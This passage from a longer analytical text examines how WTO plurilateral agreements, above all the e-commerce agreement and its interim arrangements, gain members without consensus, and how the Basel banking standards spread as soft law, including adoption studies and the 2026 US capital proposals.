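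Supporters of the package reply that developing countries received benefits in return for their concessions. Julio Lacarte Muro, the Uruguayan ambassador who chaired one of the negotiating groups, argued that a single package helps them because they can offset a loss in one area with a gain in another. In the Uruguay Round they obtained rules on agriculture and a timetable for ending textile quotas.

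WTO members also gained a stronger way to enforce their rights. Under GATT, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. Pauwelyn explains that under the WTO a defendant could no longer stop a panel from hearing the case or members from adopting its report. The new procedure also covered the former codes, so a country no longer had to be one of the few signatories to bring a case under them.

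The evidence on market access is mixed. Patel wrote in 2003 that most rich-country barriers to farm goods and textiles were still in place. He cites a 2002 IMF and World Bank paper that found developing countries generally faced higher barriers to their exports than industrial countries did. The last textile quotas expired in 2005, so his verdict on textiles was premature, but his criticism of farm subsidies has held up better.

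The gain in dispute settlement has partly disappeared. The WTO's appeals court stopped working in 2019, so a government that loses a case can keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. The arbitration group that Cambodia joined in 2026 avoids this problem, but only in disputes between its members. The obligations that developing countries accepted in return for that gain remain in force.

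### Why nobody has repeated it

The Doha Round used the same formula, but members never completed it as a package. *The History and Future of the World Trade Organization* observes that most progress since 2001 has come from bilateral, regional and plurilateral negotiations.

Even when every member agrees on a text, it may not apply to all of them. The whole membership has never ratified a new WTO agreement or amendment, according to Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023, updated September 2026). An amendment to the intellectual property agreement, meant to help poor countries import patented medicines, took effect in 2017. It applies in Côte d'Ivoire but not in neighbouring Ghana, which has not ratified it.

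The threat to leave probably explains much of the difference. In 1994 the United States and the European Community could move together to a new organisation that contained everything of value in the old one. A group that wanted to do this today would have to leave the WTO or found a successor, and persuade the other large economies to join. These now include China, which was not a member of GATT in 1994.

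### Joining without a package

Some WTO rules have spread because part of the membership accepted them voluntarily. The sponsors of these rules had to decide whether members that did not join would share the benefits.

The Information Technology Agreement began in Singapore in December 1996 with fourteen participants, counting the European Communities as one. They agreed to remove duties on computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and similar goods between 1997 and 2000, and to write the zero tariffs into their own WTO commitments. Most-favoured-nation treatment applies to those commitments, so the tariff cuts also cover imports from WTO members that did not join.

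Sharing the tariff cuts with outsiders invites free-riding, so the participants made the agreement depend on a critical mass. It would take effect only if those who joined accounted for about 90% of world trade in the products. Once nearly all the major traders had joined, the participants lost little to the few outsiders who benefited without cutting their own tariffs.

According to the WTO's *Panama submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement* (2026), the agreement now has 84 signatories and covers 203 products. In 2015 some of the signatories agreed to remove tariffs on another 201 products, including touchscreens and medical equipment, and 56 members take part in this expansion. Viet Nam and Panama asked to join the expansion in 2026.

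Panama already has duty-free access to the participants' markets, so it is joining for other reasons. Its ambassador said at a meeting in November 2026 that more open and predictable trade in technology would encourage investors. A tariff cut also lowers costs for a country's own firms and consumers, which gives governments a reason to join that they would not have with a pollution treaty. Signing does not guarantee compliance, and at the same meeting several participants complained about an extra 10% duty that Egypt charges on imported mobile phones.

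**The rules on domestic regulation of services** also benefit outsiders, but they concern procedures instead of tariffs. A government that licenses foreign architects or banks, for example, must publish its requirements, estimate how long applications will take and explain refusals. The rules grew out of talks among all members that stalled in 2011. In December 2021, 67 members announced they had finished a text, according to Global Affairs Canada's *World Trade Organisation Joint Statement Initiative on Services Domestic Regulation*.

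Each participant put the rules into its schedule, the list of its own commitments on services, rather than adding a new agreement to the WTO treaty, which would have needed consensus. WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation* explains that each participant is then legally bound to apply the rules to suppliers from every member, including members that have not adopted them. The WTO must certify each revised schedule. Governments had used the same technique for a set of telecommunications rules in the 1990s, and more countries have adopted those rules on joining the WTO.

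The services rules began to take effect in February 2024 for 71 governments that together account for 92.5% of world services trade (WTO, 2024). Developing countries can delay particular provisions for up to seven years, and the least developed need not apply them until they leave that category.

High coverage was easier to reach because the rules require little that is new. They deal mainly with procedure, and some apply only "to the extent practicable". By 2020, 112 WTO members already had equivalent obligations in at least one regional trade agreement, so about forty governments had accepted similar duties towards some partners without taking them on at the WTO. The WTO's own simulations suggest one reason for outsiders to join. If they stayed out, their incomes would rise slightly because their firms would face clearer rules abroad, but their exports would stay flat while those of participants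 grew.

The parties to the Government Procurement Agreement can keep its benefits to themselves partly because GATT had always exempted governments' purchases for their own use from its main duty to treat foreign goods like domestic ones, so outsiders had no general right of access to lose. The Tokyo Round procurement code remained optional, and its successor took effect in 1996. A revised text has been in force since 2014. The agreement covers purchases worth about $1.7 trillion a year, according to ABS News Service's *Costa Rica's and Albania's Accessions to the GPA 2012 Edge Closer* (2025). In March 2025 it had 22 parties, one more than in the USTR's older count, covering 49 WTO members.

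New parties join slowly. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Government Procurement* records that Hong Kong joined in 1997, Iceland in 2001, Armenia in 2011 and Australia in 2019. An applicant has to negotiate with the existing parties over which ministries, agencies and contracts it will open to their firms, and each party can ask for more. Costa Rica and Albania submitted what they called final offers in January 2025. China applied in 2007 and was still negotiating in 2025, as were Kazakhstan, the Kyrgyz Republic and Tajikistan.

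The procurement agreement reserves its benefits for its parties, yet it has grown much more slowly than the technology agreement, whose benefits go to all WTO members, so exclusion is not enough to draw countries in. Part of the reason may be that governments like to buy from domestic firms and a poor country may have few companies able to win contracts abroad. The terms of entry matter too. A government can join the technology agreement largely by cutting its own tariffs, whereas the parties to the procurement agreement negotiate access to their markets and can hold out for better concessions.

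## Why the e-commerce agreement is still outside the WTO rulebook

The participants in the technology and services agreements could act without the consent of other WTO members because each wrote the new promises into its own list of commitments. The participants in the Agreement on Electronic Commerce instead wanted a separate treaty, listed in Annex 4, with its own committee and dispute procedure. Other members have refused that listing twice, and since March 2026 the participants have been trying to bring the agreement into force without it.

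### From a joint statement to a narrower text

Seventy-one WTO members launched the project with a joint statement in 2017, according to Manila Bulletin's *WTO e-commerce agreement to push Philippines role in digital trade* (2025). In January 2019 a group of members announced that they would negotiate rules, with Australia, Japan and Singapore as coordinators. After five years of talks among 91 members, the coordinators issued a finished text in July 2024.

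The text was much narrower than some negotiators had wanted. Early proposals would have stopped governments from blocking the movement of business data across borders, from requiring firms to keep their servers inside the country (data localisation), and from demanding a program's source code as a condition of selling it. The United States had been the main sponsor of these rules, but it withdrew its support in October 2023, saying it needed room to settle its own policy towards large technology companies. The negotiators then left all three subjects out.

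The final text addresses cross-border data mainly in an exception that lets governments restrict transfers to protect privacy, as long as their law also gives firms some general way to transfer data. Governments that want binding rules on data have to rely on smaller agreements such as the trans-Pacific trade pact. The parties may return to the unresolved subjects later.

Dropping these rules made the text easier to sign for governments that disagree about data, and both China and the EU support it. The United States stayed out of the agreement even though the rules it no longer wanted were gone.

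### What the parties would have to do

The participants attached the full text of the agreement to the *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), which they issued in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The agreement's firmest obligation, in Article 11, bars each party from charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films, between a person in its territory and a person in another party's. The parties may still charge internal taxes on such sales, and they will review the ban in the fifth year.

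Several other articles are binding but leave room for national law:

- A court may not reject a contract or signature merely because it is electronic, except where national law provides otherwise.
- Customs authorities must accept their own forms in electronic format, unless a domestic legal requirement prevents it.
- Each party must have a law protecting the personal data of online customers, but separate laws for particular sectors are enough.
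- Each party must act against unsolicited commercial messages, and may choose whether to require consent, an opt-out or some other way of reducing them.
- Telecommunications regulators may not have a financial stake in the companies they supervise.

Much of the rest commits governments only to "endeavour" to do things such as share information on cyberattacks or publish government data in a usable format. The article on internet access lists benefits that users should have but explicitly does not require any party to adopt measures to provide them.

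The agreement gives poorer countries more time to comply. A developing country can choose which provisions to delay, for up to five years and then two more, and no one can bring a case against a least developed country during its first seven years as a party.

The participants expect large gains. *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (DFAT, 2026), a joint press release from Australia's foreign ministry and its partners, cites WTO and OECD research estimating that not implementing the agreement costs about $159 billion of trade a year. The same research estimates that global GDP would rise by $8.7 trillion by 2040 if every WTO member implemented it. Gains this large seem unlikely unless governments do much more than the agreement's many soft clauses require. The figures also assume universal membership, which the participants have been unable to get.

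### How an Annex 4 request works

The procedure under Article X:9 is short.

1. The parties to an agreement ask ministers to add it to Annex 4. Between ministerial conferences they can ask the General Council, in which every member has a seat. The e-commerce group did so on 18 February 2025, and again with a revised request on 16 December 2025.
2. Members discuss the request, and the chair finds out whether anyone objects.
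3. A single objection defeats the request, and the objector does not have to show that the agreement would harm it. The group may ask again at a later meeting, as often as it likes.
4. If nobody objects, the agreement joins Annex 4. The WTO's Director-General then holds the official documents, and the organisation's staff and committees can serve the agreement without any doubt about their authority.

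Annex 4 agreements bind only the members that accept them, so a member could have allowed the e-commerce agreement into Annex 4 without taking on any obligation. Objections such as India's are therefore hard to explain by the content of the rules. These objections are about what kind of organisation the WTO would become if groups of members could regularly add treaties to it.

### The interim route

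On 28 March 2026, during the Yaoundé conference, the participants adopted an extra annex that lets the agreement operate until it enters Annex 4, when the annex lapses.

The agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. An acceptance is a formal document in which a government binds itself to the agreement after finishing its domestic procedures, and the EU's single document counts as 27 acceptances. Any WTO member may accept without negotiating terms of entry, as applicants to the procurement agreement must. But the agreement does not apply between two members if either one, when it joins, chooses not to apply it to the other.

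The Director-General acts as depositary, the official who keeps the original text, receives acceptances and notifies the parties of them. WTO staff are to service the agreement. A committee of the parties oversees it and reports every year to the General Council, and any WTO member can become an observer by giving written notice. The committee can propose amendments only by consensus, the same rule that is holding up the agreement in the WTO.

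The participants had to improvise most on settling disputes. The WTO's own system covers only WTO agreements, so they copied its rules into their annex and gave the committee the role of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body. The WTO's appeals court cannot hear cases, so appeals go to arbitration, as in the group that Cambodia joined.

This arrangement gives the participants most of what inclusion in Annex 4 would have. They would still prefer inclusion, and the declaration commits them to keep seeking it.

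### Counting the participants

Published counts of the agreement's supporters differ, partly because they measure different things.

| Count | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| 71 | Members behind the 2017 statement |
| 91 | Members that took part in the negotiations |
| 72 or 73 | Members that support the finished text |
| 66 or 67 | Members that adopted the interim arrangements |
| 45 | Acceptances needed for the agreement to take effect |

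The counts of 66 and 67 probably differ because the EU is a WTO member in its own right alongside its 27 member states. The declaration lists 39 governments and the EU, which makes 66 members if the EU is counted as its 27 states and 67 if the EU itself is counted too. The press release from Yaoundé gave 66. eTrade for all, a development partnership that reposted a WTO notice in June, gave 67 for the same declaration on the same day, so a late signature is a less likely explanation. The difference between 72 and 73 may have the same cause.

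Some supporters of the text have not adopted the interim route. Before the conference, Digital Watch's *E-commerce agreement expected to move forward on an interim basis* reported that at least 70 of the 72 supporters would probably sign. About six did not. Chile, one of the six, announced in June that it would join soon, but the number of participants usually given was still 67 in October.

Even if all 39 other participants accepted the agreement, they would be six short of the 45 acceptances it needs, so it cannot take effect before the EU accepts unless several new members join. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, which leaves only 18 to come from the others. The European Commission proposed in July 2026 that the EU conclude the agreement, and the proposal lists approval by the Council of the EU among the necessary steps. Switzerland is still holding its domestic consultation. In June Singapore's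 ambassador called mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible" target for reaching 45.

### The quarrel over the Director-General

The depositary's mostly clerical job became the centre of the dispute. On 10 June 2026 the Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, sent members a certified copy of the agreement. Kanth (2026), in *DG accused of legitimising "illegal" JSI E-Commerce Agreement*, quoted unnamed trade envoys who saw this as a gross violation of the WTO treaty. He was writing for the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group that opposes plurilateral deals at the WTO.

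The General Council discussed the matter in May, and India and Pakistan put it back on the agenda for 14 and 15 July. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long debate in which the critics included governments that normally support plurilateral work.

Pakistan had no problem with the substance of the agreement, but objected that the participants planned to use the Director-General and WTO staff, including in disputes, after failing to get consensus and without consulting other members. It thought this undermined members' control of the WTO and prejudged the separate talks on reform. India raised similar concerns, asked about the proposed committee, and told the meeting that the interim arrangements could set precedents with "fundamental ramifications". It had also submitted written questions on their institutional basis.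 The United States said the e-commerce agreement "is not a WTO agreement", and Brazil also questioned its status.

Singapore and China defended the arrangements. Okonjo-Iweala replied that the certification of the text complied fully with international law and no WTO rule prevented it, but urged the participants to sort out their position with the other members. The group's coordinators circulated written answers to India on 24 September.

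In *The unravelling of the WTO's institutional sanctity*, Mohamadieh (2026) argues that the WTO treaty gives the Director-General no power to act for the e-commerce agreement. Article XIV makes the Director-General depositary of the treaty and its annexes, and the e-commerce agreement is in none of those annexes. She adds that the work uses the time of the WTO's legal staff, whom all members pay for, and that the participants could have asked one of their own governments to do it.

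The WTO's staff have answered that nothing in the treaty stops the Director-General from serving as depositary for other agreements, and that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and United Nations practice support this. Mohamadieh instead reads the treaty's silence as a limit on an official who has only the powers members gave her. The staff's reading seems reasonable for receiving and copying documents. It is harder to extend to running a committee and supporting disputes, which would cost much more and look much more like administering a WTO agreement.

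Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand legal academic whose views Kanth reports, is more worried about precedent. She argues that the talks never had a mandate from the membership and that the treaty does not provide for an "interim plurilateral". She says that if a group can obtain a depositary, a secretariat and a place in the WTO's document series without consensus, members will have no incentive to meet the consensus requirement. Plurilateral agreements would become normal, and the WTO's scope would have no clear limit. She also warns that a group could keep adding subjects to an open-ended agreement and bypass negotiations that all members had agreed to hold. In her view, powerful members would benefit at the expense of developing countries.

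Her point about incentives is strong, since the interim route makes failing to get consensus matter less. But it still matters, or the participants would not keep asking for Annex 4. Her last point fits this case less well, because the participants include Benin, Burkina Faso, The Gambia and Laos, and the most powerful WTO member is among the critics.

The American position is hard to follow. Kelsey notes that in March Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, spoke favourably of "interim plurilaterals", which he described as voluntary and temporary agreements that could go ahead without full consensus. Four months later the United States was challenging the arrangement that most resembled his description. Envoys told Kanth that it had pulled out over sharp differences with the group. The United States may accept interim deals in principle but oppose a larger role for the WTO's staff,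 which it has long complained about.

At the General Council meeting on 5 and 6 October, the United States again criticised Okonjo-Iweala, arguing that she had no authority to act as depositary while members were blocking the agreement's entry into the rulebook. The EU disagreed, as Trade β Blog reported. The meeting ended without decisions on this or any other substantive issue, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

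### The moratorium that lapsed

The need for consensus can also end a rule that already covers every member. In 1998 WTO members agreed to a temporary moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which they renewed about every two years. Some developing countries, including India, have long complained that it costs them revenue as films, books and software are delivered online instead of shipped.

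At Yaoundé, ministers considered extending the e-commerce moratorium until 31 December 2030. A group led by the United States later said this date "worked for nearly all WTO Members", in a statement reported by Third World Network. The extension needed consensus, however, and the moratorium lapsed after 28 years. In May the new chair of the General Council, Clare Kelly of New Zealand, reported no progress in her consultations, according to Kanth (2026) in *Trade*. In September it was still unclear whether the United States would accept the usual two-year extension, and by October the moratorium had still not been renewed.

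The objectors left existing rules in place when they blocked the Annex 4 requests, but they ended a rule when they blocked renewal of the moratorium, which had an expiry date and could continue only by consensus. A rule that binds every member can therefore be more fragile than one that binds a few, if it has to be renewed periodically.

Since 8 May 2026, the co-sponsors of a joint communication have continued to charge no such duties among themselves, according to SUFE's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum* (2026). This appears to be the initiative that the United States is pursuing with more than twenty other members. Once the e-commerce agreement takes effect, its ban, which has no expiry date, would protect a second, overlapping group. A promise that had covered the whole WTO is thus turning into two promises among smaller groups, and governments outside both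 are free to charge the duties.

### A larger agreement with the same result

The investment facilitation agreement is evidence that more support alone would not bring the e-commerce agreement into the WTO rulebook. The e-commerce group represents about 40% of WTO members. The investment facilitation group is nearly twice as large, with 131 members, but its agreement is also still outside the rulebook. Its sponsors first asked for a place in Annex 4 at the Abu Dhabi conference in February 2024, and that request and every later one failed.

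The investment agreement is also hard to dismiss as a project of rich countries, because its supporters include 94 developing economies, 29 of them among the least developed. India's commerce ministry said in March that it wanted members to discuss general safeguards before admitting any particular agreement.

Some supporters of the investment agreement also seem unsure about plurilateral agreements in general. In October the African, Caribbean and Pacific group, which has 64 members in the WTO, circulated a paper on reform that was unenthusiastic about them. The group insisted that such agreements must concern subjects within the WTO's mandate, an argument India has used against the investment agreement, and that they were not a "fallback" for when consensus fails. Yet 40 of the group's members participate in the investment agreement, as Trade β Blog pointed out. Perhaps these governments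 like this agreement but fear future ones. If so, not all of its 131 participants would support making plurilateral agreements easier to adopt.

### India's principles for safeguards

India's position moved a little in 2026. At Yaoundé, it hinted that it might relax its opposition. At a summit in New Delhi, the BRICS group of large emerging economies recognised a need to find "appropriate pathways" for bringing plurilateral agreements into the WTO. A few days later, on 16 September, India circulated "guiding principles" for developing safeguards on such agreements. China, also a BRICS member, opposes India's resistance.

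Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether this is a real change. India repeated its hard line in another paper as recently as December 2025, and it may mainly want to appear more conciliatory. The September paper sets out principles, but members would still have to negotiate the safeguards themselves. The paper is also part of wider talks on WTO reform, so India could insist on waiting until members agree on the whole package. It is unclear whether meeting the safeguards would be enough to get the two existing agreements admitted.

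The prospects for those talks are poor. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) found no real progress on any WTO subject by early October and attributed this to governments' preoccupation with wars, energy prices and constantly changing tariffs. The WTO (2026) reported that members who met on 23 October welcomed a shift towards more substantive discussion. Four days later the blog's headline was *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). The chair had set aside November for members to discuss the recent papers, including India's.

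None of the proposals is likely to remove the veto, because all members want to keep the consensus rule, even those it now frustrates. The e-commerce group therefore needs to ensure that no member objects. Recruiting more members to the group may not be enough, since this has not worked for the investment agreement. Softening the text would not satisfy Pakistan, which already accepts its substance.

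Refusing the single undertaking meant risking a loss of market access, but nobody is threatening India with a similar loss. India can object at every meeting and keep all its rights as a WTO member. The main consequence is that it displeases other developing countries that want the investment agreement.

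## How Basel banking standards spread without a treaty

The Basel banking standards are soft law, and each national regulator decides alone whether to apply them. The Basel Committee (2025), which writes them, says its decisions have no legal force, even for its members. No government could therefore have blocked the standards by objecting at a meeting, as India can do to keep an agreement among other states out of the WTO rulebook. This let the standards spread easily, but it also let regulators adopt only the parts they liked, as some of the most powerful members have done.

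### The Committee and the 8% rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central bankers and bank supervisors who meet in Basel, Switzerland. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich industrial economies, founded it in 1974. In 1988 its members came from Belgium, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2009 it admitted most of the large emerging economies, including Brazil, China and India. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, none of which is a low-income country.

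A bank's capital is its owners' money, mainly what shareholders have paid in and the profits the bank has kept. Losses use up this money before they reach depositors. Basel I required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, with at least half of it in Tier 1 capital, the most reliable kind. Risk-weighting counts each asset at a percentage of its value, based on how risky regulators think it is. Under Basel I, rich-country government bonds counted at 0%, most home mortgages at 50% and ordinary business loans at 100%.

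Suppose a bank has $200 million in government bonds, $400 million in mortgages and $400 million in business loans. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 200 + 400 = $600 million, so it needs $48 million of capital, including $24 million of Tier 1. If it has only $45 million, its ratio is 45/600, or 7.5%. To reach 8%, it can raise another $3 million from shareholders or replace $37.5 million of business loans with government bonds, which cuts its risk-weighted assets to $562.5 million.

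Basel II kept the 8% minimum but changed the weights, which banks could now base on credit ratings or, if their supervisor agreed, their own statistical models. If the bank's models gave its business loans an average weight of 60%, its risk-weighted assets would fall to $440 million and it would need only $35.2 million of capital, even though its loans had not changed. For some of the largest banks, Basel II cut required capital by close to 30%.

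Basel III, which the Committee agreed in stages from 2010, raised the Tier 1 minimum from 4% to 6% and added a buffer of 2.5%. Banks can draw on the buffer in bad times, but then face limits on what they pay shareholders and staff. Basel III also introduced rules on liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that a bank keeps for emergencies. In 2017 the Committee added an output floor, which prevents a bank from using its own models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. For the bank above, with its Basel I weights, the floor would be $435 million.

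Each version was harder to apply than the last. Basel I was 30 pages long, Basel II more than 300 and Basel III more than 600.

### Why regulators outside the Committee copied the standards

One reason regulators adopted the Basel standards was to help their banks expand abroad. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may license a foreign bank only if authorities at home supervise the whole banking group, and EU member states may restrict banks from countries whose rules fall short of the EU's. In the 2000s, American and European officials used the Basel standards as their common reference point for these judgements (Jones and Zeitz 2019, *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*). A bank that failed the test might have to open a separate subsidiary, which costs more than a branch because the group cannot move money as freely. The political scientist Hyoung-kyu Chey found that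 Taiwan and South Korea adopted Basel I because their regulators feared that foreign markets would otherwise close to their banks.

The standard-setters could withhold access to the New York or London banking markets, much as a club can exclude non-members, although the Basel Committee never created a formal penalty for outsiders. Unlike in the Brussels effect, much of the spread came through regulators' licensing decisions.

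Governments also wanted to reassure investors, who cannot easily judge how sound a foreign bank is and treat compliance with the Basel standards as a sign of soundness. Fitch, a credit rating agency, marked Colombian banks down against their international peers because Colombia had not fully aligned its rules with Basel III. A leading banker in Ghana argued that the country needed Basel II to keep up in attracting capital, since Nigeria and other African markets were already bringing their laws into line with it.

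Copying the standards saved regulators the trouble of designing their own. It also gave them some protection from blame when a bank failed, because they had followed international practice.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank recommended Basel I to all countries, but their advice on the later versions was inconsistent. Belize reported in the survey that it was not applying Basel II on the direct advice of the IMF, while the IMF strongly advocated Basel II in francophone West Africa. Their influence therefore helps explain the spread of Basel I more than that of Basel II.

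All of these reasons could apply even if the standards suited a country's banks poorly. A regulator could probably get much of the benefit by adopting only the easier parts.

### What they took and what they left

By 2015, 71 of the 100 jurisdictions in a 2017 study by Jones and Zeitz were applying some of Basel II, and 41 were applying some of Basel III. Jones and Zeitz used a survey by the Financial Stability Institute, a body attached to the Bank for International Settlements that trains supervisors, and counted a component as applied once a regulator had published a final rule.

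The averages, 3.52 of ten Basel II components and 1.34 of eight Basel III components, include the jurisdictions that adopted none. Those that adopted at least one averaged about five components of Basel II and three of Basel III. Fifteen jurisdictions had adopted eight or more components of Basel II, while 18 had adopted only one or two. Five had adopted six or more components of Basel III.

Basel II has three pillars, which the Committee designed to reinforce one another: minimum capital, supervision and public disclosure by banks. Of the 71 adopters, 39 had taken something from all three. Most of the other 32 had left out supervision, disclosure or both, which were meant to keep banks honest about their capital. Only 19 jurisdictions let banks use their own risk models, and that number had not risen since 2010, perhaps because the financial crisis had damaged the reputation of such models.

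Of the 41 jurisdictions that had begun implementing Basel III, 34 had adopted its stricter definition of capital and 21 its main liquidity rule. Only ten had adopted the new rules on the risk that a trading partner defaults on a derivative, a contract whose value depends on some other price. These rules matter little where banks trade few derivatives.

More countries might have adopted Basel III with time, since the standard was only about four years old. Basel II would probably have gained fewer, because its adoption had already levelled off.

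### Why some countries took more than others

Jones and Zeitz mostly reject the idea that countries held back from adopting Basel standards because their banks could not afford the extra capital. Many developing countries already demanded more capital than Basel did, and more than a third of African regulators set requirements above both Basel II and Basel III. In a 2011 World Bank survey of regulators outside the Committee, only 15% said that Basel II had significantly changed how much capital their banks held. The capital rules were among the parts that countries adopted most often.

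The complexity of the Basel standards can limit their spread. A supervisor who allows banks to use internal models must be able to check them, and to withdraw permission from a powerful bank that uses them badly. Basel II also relies on credit ratings, which only the largest companies have in much of the world. Without ratings, most loans get almost the same risk weights as under Basel I, so a regulator gains little by switching.

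A third explanation is that support for the standards depends on who stands to gain. Large banks with foreign business tend to favour them, and small banks with little capital tend to lose from them. Powerful family-owned banks in Malaysia and Thailand resisted the disclosure rules, which would have revealed how much they lent to firms connected to them. Governments that direct credit to favoured industries also have reason to avoid rules that give supervisors more independence.

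To test these ideas, they ran regressions on Basel II adoption in 2008 and Basel III adoption in 2015. In 2008, 115 jurisdictions outside the Committee had adopted an average of 2.11 Basel II components. Each regression compared countries on one factor while holding constant the depth of the financial sector, measured by credit to private borrowers as a share of GDP.

| Difference between two countries | Extra Basel II components | Extra Basel III components |
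|---|---|---|
| Private credit higher by 39% of GDP | about 2 | 0.31 |
| At least one home bank operates abroad | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| Score for regulatory quality higher by 0.7 points | about 1 | no clear effect |
| Stock market value higher by 131% of GDP | 1.31 | no clear effect |
| Credit information index higher by 3 points | 0.42 | no clear effect |

Countries whose banking assets were concentrated in a few large banks also adopted more of the standards, as did those that already relied on private auditors and ratings to monitor banks. Countries that had adopted more of Basel II tended to adopt more of Basel III. The foreign-owned share of banking assets and the capital that banks already held made no clear difference.

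These results only partly support the complexity explanation. When Jones and Zeitz tested supervisory capacity directly, using the number of supervisors per bank and an index of supervisors' powers, they found no effect. They suspect the staffing data are unreliable, which is plausible because China reported 16,546 supervisors and New Zealand reported seven. If so, the main evidence for complexity is which parts of the standards countries skipped and the finding that countries with better regulators were more likely to allow internal models.

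The samples were also small, between 28 and 98 jurisdictions, because many poorer countries lacked data. Countries with deep financial sectors also tend to have better regulators and larger stock markets, so Jones and Zeitz could not put all the factors into one regression and separate their effects. The Basel II estimate for banks abroad is significant only at the weakest of the usual levels. Jones and Zeitz call the results "proofs of concept", and the evidence does not justify a stronger claim.

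### Following other regulators

Jones and Zeitz (2019) asked whether regulators responded to what particular other regulators had done. They compared Colombia and Madagascar, which each had six foreign-owned banks in 2008. Colombia's came from Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had all made considerable progress with Basel II. Some of Madagascar's came from Mauritius and Mali, which had made much less. Colombia had adopted six of the ten components and Madagascar one.

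For each country outside the Committee, they averaged the number of Basel II components in force in the countries it was linked to. If a country's banks had branches or subsidiaries in two places, one with two components and the other with eight, its score for that link was five. They did this for four links:

- the home countries of foreign banks operating in it
- the countries where its own banks operated
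- fellow members of 12 international networks of bank supervisors
- countries with the same credit rating, which compete with it for investors.

As a check, they added a fifth link, to its main trading partners. If trade predicted adoption as well as banking did, the banking links might only reflect general openness.

In 2008, two links mattered when all five were in the model. Each additional component adopted in the places where a country's banks operated was associated with 0.57 more components adopted at home. Each additional component adopted by fellow members of supervisors' networks was associated with 1.09 more. Trade and incoming foreign banks had no clear effect, and the result for foreign banks weakens the example of Colombia and Madagascar.

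The pattern changed in 2013, when competition for investors was the only link with a clear effect. Three more components adopted by a country's competitors were associated with 0.83 more in the country itself. Jones and Zeitz attribute the change to the Committee's expansion. China, Brazil and South Korea had joined by then, and most of the remaining non-members were smaller economies with fewer banks abroad.

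The result for supervisors' networks held up better in the study's other tests than the result for banks abroad, which disappeared under a different method. The estimated size of the network effect is hard to take literally, since it would mean that regulators did slightly more than match their peers. Regulators who join the same network may also already have similar banking systems or the same advisers. The study controlled for region and several national characteristics, but it cannot rule out that such similarities explain the result. Still, it is good evidence that regulators respond to what particular peers and competitors do, and that they might adopt a standard for reasons unrelated to how well it suits their country.

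### Departures by the standard-setters

Some of the Basel Committee's most important members did not apply the standards in full, although its members had committed to doing so. Non-members had no obligation to apply them in full.

American regulators helped write Basel II but applied only its most advanced approaches, and required them only of the largest internationally active banks. Thousands of smaller banks stayed on rules derived from Basel I. The first of the large banks began using Basel II models to set their capital requirements only in 2014, ten years after the Committee agreed the standard. India also exempted smaller banks from the more complex rules.

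Members began to review one another partly because take-up of Basel II was slow. Since 2012 the Basel Committee has run a programme in which assessors from other member countries compare a jurisdiction's rules with the standards and publish a report. They grade the rules as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

In December 2014 the assessors graded the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant overall. They found most parts compliant or largely compliant, but objected in particular that the EU required less capital for loans to small and medium-sized firms. They also objected that it exempted many derivatives with non-financial companies, pension funds and governments from a charge for the risk that the other party's credit would worsen.

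A poor grade carries no penalty, and the EU kept both concessions when it later revised its rules. Brazil and Switzerland, by contrast, amended their regulations while the assessors were still at work, which improved their grades. The reviews can therefore lead members that care about their grades to change their rules, but they did not change the EU rules that governments there wanted to keep.

The Basel Committee has begun its next round of reviews, which cover the rules on borrowing relative to total assets and the final Basel III changes to risk weights. It expects to publish the reports between late 2026 and mid-2030, including two on the United States in the second quarters of 2027 and 2029.

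### The American rewrite of 2026

The assessors will have new American rules to grade. In July 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed with roughly $200 billion in assets, US agencies proposed rules to apply the final part of Basel III. Large banks opposed them, and the agencies issued a second version on 19 March 2026. *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, compares the two proposals.

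| Subject | 2023 proposal | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that must use the full new method | $100 billion or more in assets | Generally $700 billion or more; others may opt in |
| Home mortgages | Weights 20 percentage points above Basel | Basel weights for the largest banks |
| Output floor | 72.5% | None |
| Past losses from fraud, errors and lawsuits | Could raise a bank's requirement | No effect |
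| Minimum collateral for some lending against securities | Included | Dropped |

Some of the omissions matter less than they seem to. The output floor limits what banks can gain from their own models, but the new proposal stops banks using models for credit and operational risk and allows them only for trading, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). The Basel text itself lets national regulators ignore past losses, and neither the EU nor the United Kingdom adopted the minimum collateral rule.

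Other changes are harder to reconcile with the Basel text. In setting the charge for operational risk, the proposal would measure fee income after subtracting expenses and count only 30% of net income from businesses such as investment management. It would also keep a 100% risk weight for many of banks' smaller equity stakes, for which Basel III generally sets 250%.

The $700 billion threshold is defensible, because the Committee wrote its standards for internationally active banks, and smaller American banks with a lot of cross-border business are in the same category as those above the threshold. But a bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank would be exempt from most of the new method. After a five-year transition, it would still have to count unrealised losses on many of its securities, the kind of loss that brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

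The agencies proposed two other rules at the same time, one changing the extra requirement for the largest global banks and the other revising the simpler method that most banks use. Together, the three proposals would lower capital requirements for banks of all sizes, according to OBA's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The agencies justified part of the reduction as a return to international standards, although the Committee meant those standards as a minimum that countries could exceed.

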